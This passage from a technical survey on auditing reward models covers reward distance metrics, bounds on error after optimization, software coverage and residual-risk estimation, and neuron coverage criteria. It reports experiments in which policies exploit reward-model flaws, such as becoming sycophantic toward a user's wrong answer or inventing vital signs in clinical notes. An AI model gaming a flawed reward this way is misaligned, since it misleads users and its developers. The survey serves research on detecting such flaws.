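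By contrast, the choice of distribution hardly affected the learned rewards' distances, which varied by less than a factor of two and kept the same order in all three columns. Ordinary sampling was enough to separate the good rewards from the bad ones.

The reward learned from demonstrations also shows an error-regret mismatch, though nobody designed it to. The learning method trains a policy alongside the reward, and this policy earned a respectable −5.43. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues infer that the reward was reasonable on the first policy's transitions but not on those the new policy tried.

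### The same product in language models

Tang, Chen and He (2026) derived a similar bound for language models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. The average error in the reward after optimization is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution. C is the root-mean-square, over that same distribution, of the ratio between a response's probability after optimization and its probability in the training distribution.

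If the policy moves all its output to a response that had a one-in-a-million probability, C is 1,000. A reward model that is wrong by 1 on this response alone has a root-mean-square error of 0.001, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the error under the new policy. If the policy only doubles the probability of half its responses and drops the rest, C is about 1.4, so the original test remains informative. Best-of-N also limits how much the error can grow. With N = 64, a mean absolute error of 0.001 under the reference policy can become at most 0.064.

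### STARC's objection to EPIC

A regret bound in units of true reward is hard to interpret without knowing how much reward was available. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound grows with ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same reward. Suppose the coverage distribution includes transitions that can never happen in the environment, and two rewards both assign them huge values. These shared values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero even if the rewards are exact opposites on every possible transition. The regret from optimizing the wrong reward may then be small compared with ‖R‖₂ but equal to the full difference in reward between the best and worst policies.

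They also proved that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. So a small EPIC distance doesn't ensure a small loss relative to what was achievable, and a large one doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, co-authored the paper.

Skalse and colleagues propose replacing EPIC with a family of distances called STARC. A STARC distance removes potential shaping and any change that leaves the average reward of each action in each state the same. It then rescales the rewards and measures how far apart they are. Regret as a share of the achievable range is at most a constant times this distance, and the distance also gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, one STARC distance had a correlation with regret of 0.856, compared with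 0.778 for EPIC.

The better theory still has a coverage problem. If the distance gives very little weight to a transition that a policy can reach, the constant in the bound has to be large. Estimating the distance from samples also adds noise. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards at 0.90, when the correct value was 0. Their estimates for random and opposite rewards were 1.38 and 1.71, so the method ranked the rewards correctly, but an auditor could not have used 0.90 in a regret bound. EPIC and STARC also need the true reward or a trusted substitute for comparison, and developers rarely have either outside benchmarks.

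### Worst cases and trained networks

Fluri et al. give the main reply to their own negative theorems. Their definition counts a distribution as unsafe if a single harmful reward model fits the data, whether or not training would ever find that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that reward learning should too. He presents the theorems as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses, and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse). It is still an open question how far the theorems explain failures in practice.

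The reply can rest on either of two claims. The reward model may generalize well enough to score a harmful answer low in any style, or the flaw may exist but policy training may not reach it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) supports the second. It studies policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward. The paper compares training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong only for a set of initially improbable outputs. The two policies stay close for a limited time.

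This is because each output's direct influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. In the simplest version of their model, where outputs share no features, a response with a probability of one half is initially reinforced 500,000 times as strongly as an equally overrated response with a probability of one in a million. This holds even with exact gradients, which account for every output, including those a real training run would never sample.

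However, the guarantee lasts only a short time. It keeps the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs within 0.05 of each other until time T, provided the badly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most 0.1/exp(10T). This assumes the largest error and the longest feature vector both have size 1. If the badly scored outputs start with a total probability of one in a million, the guarantee lasts until T is about 1.15. For it to last until T = 2, that probability must be at most about one in five billion. The bound may be pessimistic, but in real networks, raising the probability of a common response can also raise that of a rare, badly scored one when the two share features. Shang and colleagues also assume a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network.

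This result does not contradict the negative theorems, which concern the policy that perfect optimization would produce. A flaw in the reward model can largely determine that policy but hardly affect a short training run. In that case, stopping early protects the developers, and they lose that protection if they later train for longer or with a more effective algorithm.

Experiments with flaws that are uncommon, but not extremely rare, give reason for caution. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a second copy of the model, prompted to favour agreement with the user. Optimizing for this reward raised the error rate to 37.7%.

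They then corrected the reward for every answer they had labelled right or wrong. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels on answers drawn from a distribution that gives extra weight to whatever the optimized policy might produce, the error rate fell to 2.1%. They built in the flaw and calculated the optimized policy from the exponential formula, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary training would have found the flaw.

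Their second experiment, unlike the first, involved training. A small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more inventions, so a sample of eight had about a 12% chance of including at least one such note. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the model against the revised judge. After training, the share of notes with three or more inventions rose to 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the reweighted distribution.

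Another AI model, not a physician, provided the reference judgements. The audit also covered only eight notes. A sample of 300 ordinary notes would almost certainly have included the flaw, but someone would still have had to notice it.

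## Code coverage and estimates of failures not yet found

Software testers, like auditors of reward models, can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They have two established ways to judge how much their tests have missed. Coverage measures record which parts of a program the tests ran, and statistical methods use the rarest events in the tests to estimate how much remains unseen.

### A fully covered function with a bug

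This short function adjusts an answer's points for its length and gives no points to rude or off-topic answers:

```
def adjusted_score(points, words, rude, off_topic):
    if rude or off_topic:
        points = 0
    return points / (words - 10)
```

Suppose a tester runs three tests, each with 100 points and 60 words:

| Test | Rude | Off topic | Result | Coverage reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
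| 1 | yes | no | 0 | every statement |
| 2 | no | no | 2 | every branch |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 | MC/DC |

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and test 1 runs all of them. Full branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it also needs test 2. These two tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to write "or off_topic". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) catches this mistake by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 2 and 3 together show this for the off-topic condition.

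All three tests pass, but the function crashes on any ten-word answer because it divides by zero. It also gives a negative score to good answers of fewer than ten words. None of the three criteria requires the tester to try an answer with any particular number of words.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's main route to approval requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that MC/DC is a compromise. Testing every combination of n inputs to a decision takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. For 36 inputs, testing every combination would take 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

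In aviation, testers write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. Code that no test ran indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that does something nobody intended. Tests written from the code alone cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers never implemented, because there is no code for it. If the example function was also supposed to penalize false answers but didn't, the three tests would still have full coverage.

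### Coverage as a measure of test quality

Coverage would still be a good measure if test suites with higher coverage found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this in five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of each program's developer-written tests, with 1,000 subsets at each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on).

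Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutation testing because nobody knows all the real faults in a large program. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original in this way. This excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants, possibly including some real faults that the full suite had overlooked.

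They then ranked the suites by coverage and by mutants killed, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.8 means that in about 90% of pairs of suites, the one with higher coverage also kills more mutants. When suites of all sizes were analyzed together, τ for statement coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across the five programs.

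Larger test suites both cover more code and kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed always fell. In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful. They also calculated what share of the mutants on the lines a suite ran were killed by that suite. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had only a low correlation with coverage, so suites that ran more code did not test that code much more thoroughly.

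The type of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may reveal an inadequate suite, but high coverage does not show that a suite is good. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in aviation might add cost without improving quality. Their evidence for this suggestion is weaker because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, while the aviation standard requires complete coverage.

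*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-authored, disputes the method. It points out that developers write tests to exercise a feature or raise coverage, not to reach a number such as 100, and the size of the suite follows from that. Since size and coverage rise together, holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found.

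Fixing suite size causes a further problem in studies of single faults, where a suite either finds the fault or doesn't. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect it, so a random tenth of the tests finds it 91% of the time. When nearly every suite succeeds, even an ideal measure of quality could correlate with success at only about 0.56. This objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted how many of thousands of mutants each suite detected.

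Chen and colleagues ran a different comparison on 231 real faults. They tried tests in random order and kept each one that increased coverage. On average, the resulting suites found the fault more often than random suites of the same size. Once coverage could rise no further, adding tests that killed more mutants worked best. But when they removed tests from a suite that found a fault, while keeping full coverage, the smaller suite was much less likely to find it. Coverage therefore helps testers choose the next test, but reaching full coverage is a poor reason to stop adding tests.

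### The chance of seeing something new

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to help testers decide when to stop testing. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest finds some species many times and others only once, and wants to know how many species the sample has missed. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, collects a similar sample of the program's behaviour. Böhme treats each path an input takes through the code as a species.

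The Good-Turing estimate says that the probability of the next test showing a new kind of behaviour is about

f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. To see why it works, set aside one of the n tests at random. That test shows something absent from all the others only if its kind occurs once in the sample, and the chance of picking such a test is f₁/n. The next test should be about as likely to show something new, provided it comes from the same distribution.

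Suppose auditors score 10,000 responses and sort them into kinds by topic, style and type of mistake. If 150 kinds appear exactly once, an estimated 150/10,000, or 1.5%, of further responses would be of a kind that nobody has examined.

Residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a fault when no test has revealed one so far. Such a fault would be new, so the residual risk can be no higher than the probability of seeing something new. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library used in many browsers. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes and 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the estimated probability of seeing something new was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 such paths remained, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million.

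This bound can be much higher than the one from the rule of three. For 10,000 responses with no failures found, the rule of three gives 0.03%, one-fiftieth of 1.5%. But it covers only failures the inspectors would have recognized, while the Good-Turing estimate covers every unfamiliar kind of response, most of which may be harmless.

The estimate becomes less reliable when one test can reveal many new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) imagine a program whose 100th test enters a rarely used region and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that run at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%. Across eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to about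 a fifth of Good-Turing's. In four programs with known bugs, however, even the improved estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual residual risk. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a threshold would be safe but could waste a lot of time.

### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

Estimates of the failures not yet found can be too low when earlier results determine which inputs are tested next. A greybox fuzzer, for example, keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further inputs, so its tests do not all come from one distribution.

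For example, suppose a bug appears only when a file begins with three particular bytes. A file of random bytes triggers it once in 16.8 million attempts on average. A file with the correct first byte may reach new code, in which case the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer then randomly changes only the next two bytes, each attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of triggering the bug. Once it has also found the second byte and changes only the third, the chance is 1 in 256. We can learn almost nothing about this new probability from millions of earlier tests without a crash.

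*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the true risk in greybox fuzzing, where the distribution changes during the search. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk. Böhme's earlier experiment had shown a milder form of the problem. From the first 10 minutes of fuzzing, he predicted that statement coverage would be 71.7% at 15 minutes, but it was 83.3%. Most of his other predictions were within one percentage point.

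Correcting the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested an estimator that uses only the inputs generated since the fuzzer last kept a new one. In each of eight programs, its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on average. Their own estimator for greybox fuzzing gave estimates that were too high, typically by a factor of about 33.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

For language models, an evaluator can get more from each test than a yes or no. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it will show some unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request a thousand times and still have a small chance of complying. The researchers use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment:

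1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

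The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
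| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | forecast |

Even if no single query is very risky, the risk across many queries can be high. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and judging full answers. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler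 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer would not know in advance which forecasts would miss badly. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

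All of these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage, which should work best where future users resemble past ones. They did not study attackers who change their queries after seeing how the model responds.

### Applying the methods to reward models

An uncovered branch is a definite gap, because a tester can point to the line and look for an input that reaches it. A reward model has no comparable list of branches, since the software that runs a neural network performs nearly the same operations on every input. Scoring a single response may run almost all of the relevant code. The model's learning is stored in its numerical weights, so some researchers count active units in the network instead of lines of code.

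The Good-Turing estimate requires only that responses be sorted into kinds, but the choice of kinds can determine the result. If auditors sort 10,000 responses into 20 broad topics, each topic will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every distinct text as its own kind, nearly all the kinds will appear once and the estimate will be close to 100%. A figure such as 1.5% is informative about the reward model's errors only if the model tends to score all the responses of a kind correctly or all of them incorrectly.

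Optimization can also raise the share of output that belongs to unseen kinds, as it did for the one-in-a-million flaw. If unseen kinds make up 1.5% of the reference policy's output and the reward model scores them all 5β higher than everything else, their share after optimization with a KL penalty is 69%. Even if it overrates only a tenth of them by that much, that tenth grows from 0.15% of the output to 18%.

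In reinforcement learning, as in greybox fuzzing, each round builds on the outputs that succeeded before. A forecast from the reference policy's responses therefore breaks the assumption, shared by Good-Turing and the method of Jones and colleagues, that the sample comes from the same distribution as later outputs. Developers can pause training and calculate a new estimate from a fresh sample of the current policy's responses, but further training can make that estimate out of date.

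Mutation testing is easier to adapt. Developers can plant a known flaw in a copy of the reward model, such as a bonus for a certain phrase, and see whether their usual audit finds it. Repeating this with many flaws would show how often auditors recognize a flaw that is present in their sample, which they can't learn from an audit that finds no flaws. As with mutants in ordinary software, the results apply to real flaws only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them.

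## Neuron coverage as a measure of test quality

A neural network has no useful list of branches to count, so *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring how many neurons a set of tests activates. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test covers.

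Neuron coverage was meant to be a measure that a handful of tests could not bring to 100%. In each of 15 networks, built for tasks such as recognizing digits, steering a car and detecting malware, ten random inputs ran every line of code. A neuron counted as activated if its output, rescaled to between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.75. By that standard, the same inputs activated at most a third of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in the largest.

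### Full coverage in a four-neuron network

Suppose a reward model scores medical answers that may recommend drug A, drug B or both. Let a be 1 if the answer recommends drug A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for drug B. The network has four neurons, each with a threshold of 0.5:

| Answer recommends | max(0, a) | max(0, b) | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
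| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The score is the sum of the first two neurons' outputs, which is 1 for each answer. If either drug works well alone, both scores are right, and two tests have covered every neuron without finding an error.

Suppose the drugs are dangerous together, so an answer that recommends both should score 0. The network gives it 2, the highest possible score. This answer activates only the first two neurons, which the tests have already covered, so testing it would not increase coverage. If the score were instead the sum of the last two neurons, the network would score all three answers correctly, and the two tests would still have 100% coverage.

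Pei and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network mistakes a face for a car when its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. They use it to explain why random tests miss faults. But ordinary faces would activate the "nose" neuron and red cars the "red" neuron, so a test set could reach full neuron coverage and still miss this fault.

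### What the coverage goal added to DeepXplore

DeepXplore also finds errors without human labels. It needs at least two networks that do the same task, and it starts from an input on which they agree. It then follows gradients to change the input in small steps, aiming both to change one network's answer without changing the others' and to activate a neuron that no test has covered yet. The search succeeds when the networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. In one case, darkening a photograph of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, when it should have turned left.

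From 2,000 starting inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. Most of this success seems to come from searching for disagreement. When Pei and colleagues added the coverage goal in three runs on handwritten digits, neuron coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. The altered images differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more, which the researchers took as a sign of more diverse errors, but a larger change in pixels doesn't show that the errors had different causes.

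There is better evidence that neuron coverage depends on what the tests contain. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. A test set with many different digits should therefore cover more neurons than an equally large set showing only one.

### Finer criteria

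Later researchers replaced the single threshold with more detailed criteria:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections. It is the share of those sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts how often tests push neurons below or above their training ranges. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only outputs above the range.
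- Surprise coverage measures how far the pattern of neuron outputs on a test input lies from the patterns on the training data. It sorts these distances into intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach.
- NLC, short for neural coverage, treats each layer as a unit and measures how widely its neurons' outputs vary, both separately and together.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, introduced NLC. For a layer with m neurons, it is

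(1/m²) × the sum of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)| over all pairs i, j

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. The network's NLC is the total over its layers.

Suppose the training data contain only answers that recommend a single drug. For the dangerous answer, which recommends both, every neuron's output is still 0 or 1, as in training, so the answer adds nothing to k-multisection or boundary coverage. But its pattern of outputs, (1, 1, 0, 0), is new and is √2 away from the nearest training pattern. The other two answers have a distance of 0, so surprise coverage would register the dangerous answer if the intervals were narrow enough to separate the two distances.

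NLC is 0.25 for the first two answers and falls to 0.17 when the third is added, because the third answer weakens some of the relationships between neurons, such as the perfect negative correlation between the first and second neurons. Yuan and colleagues update the measure only when an input raises it, so a search guided by NLC would discard the one answer that reveals the fault. This example uses a tiny network built to illustrate the problem, and NLC may do better in a large one.

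### Studies of robustness and faults

Critics soon found that a small number of inputs could achieve high neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. In Sekhon's own tests on a small digit classifier, two inputs activated all the neurons, but a search still found many errors afterwards. Sekhon used a threshold of 0 and attributes the full coverage to neurons that are active on most inputs. At the same threshold, however, ten random inputs activated only 30.5% of the neurons on average across three digit classifiers, including that one.

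Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger study. They trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each with three methods of making adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They then retrained each classifier three times, adding the inputs from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. For each network they calculated 25 measures, including eight kinds of coverage and estimates of how much an input must change to change the network's answer. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

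Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one estimate of robustness (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the other. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was weak and appeared on one of the two datasets. Retraining on inputs that raised coverage didn't reliably make the networks more robust. Dong and colleagues point out that a programmer who finds a bug can fix it directly, while retraining may produce a rather different network.

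Dong and colleagues ran the same test set on many networks and asked whether the networks with higher coverage were more robust, so their study doesn't settle whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared many test suites on the same program, which is closer to an auditor's choice between two samples of inputs.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues addressed the auditor's question more directly by asking whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing. Yuan and colleagues report that Harel-Canada's team found no strong correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection, and that the team stressed that generated tests should look natural.

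Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They argue that most studies supporting coverage had relied on adversarial inputs, and that a criterion can respond to the artificial changes in those inputs without tracking the errors a network makes on ordinary ones. They also grouped similar errors into clusters and counted the clusters, to avoid counting the same fault repeatedly. If a network misreads 50 similar images for the same reason, for example, those errors count as one fault.

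In tests on four datasets and five networks, neuron coverage was not correlated with the number of faults or with the diversity of the images. A measure called geometric diversity did much better, and it doesn't require running the network under test. A separate image-recognition network first turns each image into a list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Geometric diversity is the squared volume of the shape that these arrows span. For two arrows of length 1 at an angle θ, it equals sin²θ, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Two near-duplicate images therefore score close to 0, however many neurons they activate.

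### The case for NLC

Yuan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think the problem is that the older criteria treat neurons separately. To test whether NLC does better, they compared three sets of images: 10,000 real test images, 10,000 images made by adding noise to 100 of those, and 100,000 made the same way. The real images are the most diverse, so they should have the highest coverage. In most cases, the older criteria instead gave the largest set the highest value. For one classifier, NLC was 1.03 for the real images, 0.47 for the 100,000 noisy ones and 0.05 for the 10,000 noisy ones.

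They then compared ordinary test images with adversarial ones. Neuron coverage was lower for the adversarial images, even though almost all of them caused errors. NLC and boundary coverage were both higher, so both seemed to detect faults. As a control, the researchers made adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. For one type of attack, boundary coverage was still higher than on the ordinary test set, even though that set was ten times larger, so it was responding to the unusual pixels rather than to errors. NLC stayed below its value for the test set.

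NLC also helped to generate tests. Yuan and colleagues altered images by changing their brightness, angle or texture, and kept an altered image if it raised a given criterion:

| Guidance | Images kept | Images that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 10,000 | 4,730 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 |
| Boundary coverage | 10 | 8 |
| K-multisection coverage | 0 | 0 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 |

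This is the strongest result in favour of any of these criteria. The guided searches could try up to 50 alterations before keeping one, while the random search kept its first, so the result does not compare errors found for equal effort. However, only the guided searches had a limit on how far they could change an image.

Even so, Yuan and colleagues don't claim that a high NLC value means a network is well tested. NLC has no maximum, and they advise developers to raise it as far as they can. They also warn that 100% neuron coverage still leaves many combinations of neuron states unexamined.

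### Transformer language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but reward models for chatbots are usually transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on six transformers, from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion). The criteria included neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage and two versions of NLC. Four of the six tasks were text classification, for example by topic or sentiment, and the other two were translation and summarization.

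To test whether coverage responds to errors, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made one set of altered texts that the model got wrong and another, with similar alterations, that it still got right. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

Adding texts that caused errors often raised coverage substantially, but adding harmless texts raised it nearly as much. In one type of transformer, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Averaged over all criteria and models, the difference was about 0.3 points (the paper gives both 0.32 and 0.28). Several of the differences were statistically significant, so the criteria may be slightly sensitive to errors, but an auditor could not tell from a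 rise in coverage whether the new inputs caused any.

The criteria were much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 varied texts with two sets, one larger than the other, made by altering a small number of those texts. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. In another test, they compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

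These results weaken the case for NLC. The original version always gave the varied texts the highest value but usually ranked the two artificial sets in the wrong order. Its value also fell every time the researchers added texts that caused errors. The second version ignores inputs that lower the value, much as Yuan and colleagues recommend, but its results depended on the order of the texts. Neither version rose significantly more for errors than for harmless changes. Boundary coverage, which had done badly in the earlier study, ranked the sets correctly every time.

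Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for classification errors. They altered texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and counted how many of 10,000 altered texts changed the model's answer:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
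| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 percentage points. All three criteria together added 4.56 points, or 29% more errors than random changes produced. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match any of these results. The combined search took about four and a half minutes of computing for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarization, so it may be worth running where checking outputs takes little effort.

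### Covered neurons in uncovered combinations

Counting neurons separately is a weak test because a network's output depends on how the neurons' activities combine. The classifier with 268 neurons has 35,778 pairs of neurons, and each pair has four possible combinations of on and off. The whole network has 2²⁶⁸ possible patterns, or about 10⁸⁰, though many of these can never occur. Two well-chosen inputs might cover all 268 neurons while producing only two of the patterns.

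Sekhon proposed a criterion based on groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. Tests must produce every combination of on and off for each pair within the group. This would expose the fault in the drug example, since tests would have to activate the first two neurons together. Full coverage is also much harder to reach. In three digit classifiers, 550 inputs generated to raise coverage reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% on the new criterion. The largest classifier had 651,720 groups. Sekhon did not check whether test sets that scored higher on the criterion found more faults.

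Covering every combination would still not be enough, because an active neuron's output can vary widely. Suppose a reward model has a neuron whose output is max(0, (words − 50)/100) and adds this output to the score. An answer of 150 words activates the neuron and gains a reasonable 1 point. A padded answer of 5,000 words activates the same neuron and gains 49.5 points. If the training answers were all much shorter, boundary coverage would register the padded answer, but only if the tests included it.

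None of these studies tested a reward model, so applying their results to one is an inference. The classifiers in the study by Ren and colleagues are a fairly close comparison because they are language models with an added layer for the task, and many reward models have the same structure with a single score as the output. The main difference is what counts as an error. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a reward model's score can be slightly too high on many inputs without changing which response scores highest, or far too high on a few that a policy will then learn to produce. Coverage records only which neurons were active, so it doesn't measure whether the score was right.

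If the results carry over, coverage would be most useful for building the audit sample. Developers who can label only 1,000 responses could use a diversity measure to avoid choosing 1,000 similar ones. They could also adapt DeepXplore's method by training two reward models and looking for responses that the two rank differently. This search would miss errors the models share, a weakness that Sekhon observed in classifiers. For example, two reward models trained on the same comparisons might both learn to favour long answers.

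Researchers could test neuron coverage directly by planting known flaws in copies of a reward model, as in mutation testing. They could then draw many audit samples of the same size and check whether those with higher coverage contain more inputs that reveal the flaws.

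## Scoring every possible one-token answer

Coverage criteria estimate how well a few tests represent a huge set of inputs. If the set is small enough, a tester can try every input and needs no estimate. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for reward models by asking one question and scoring every possible one-token answer.

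The idea comes from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who argued in 2014 that engineers should test mathematical functions on every 32-bit floating-point number. Computers use this format to store numbers with a fractional part as strings of 32 ones and zeros, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. According to a comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc*, a test program for a command-line tool, checking them all took 12 minutes without parallel processing.

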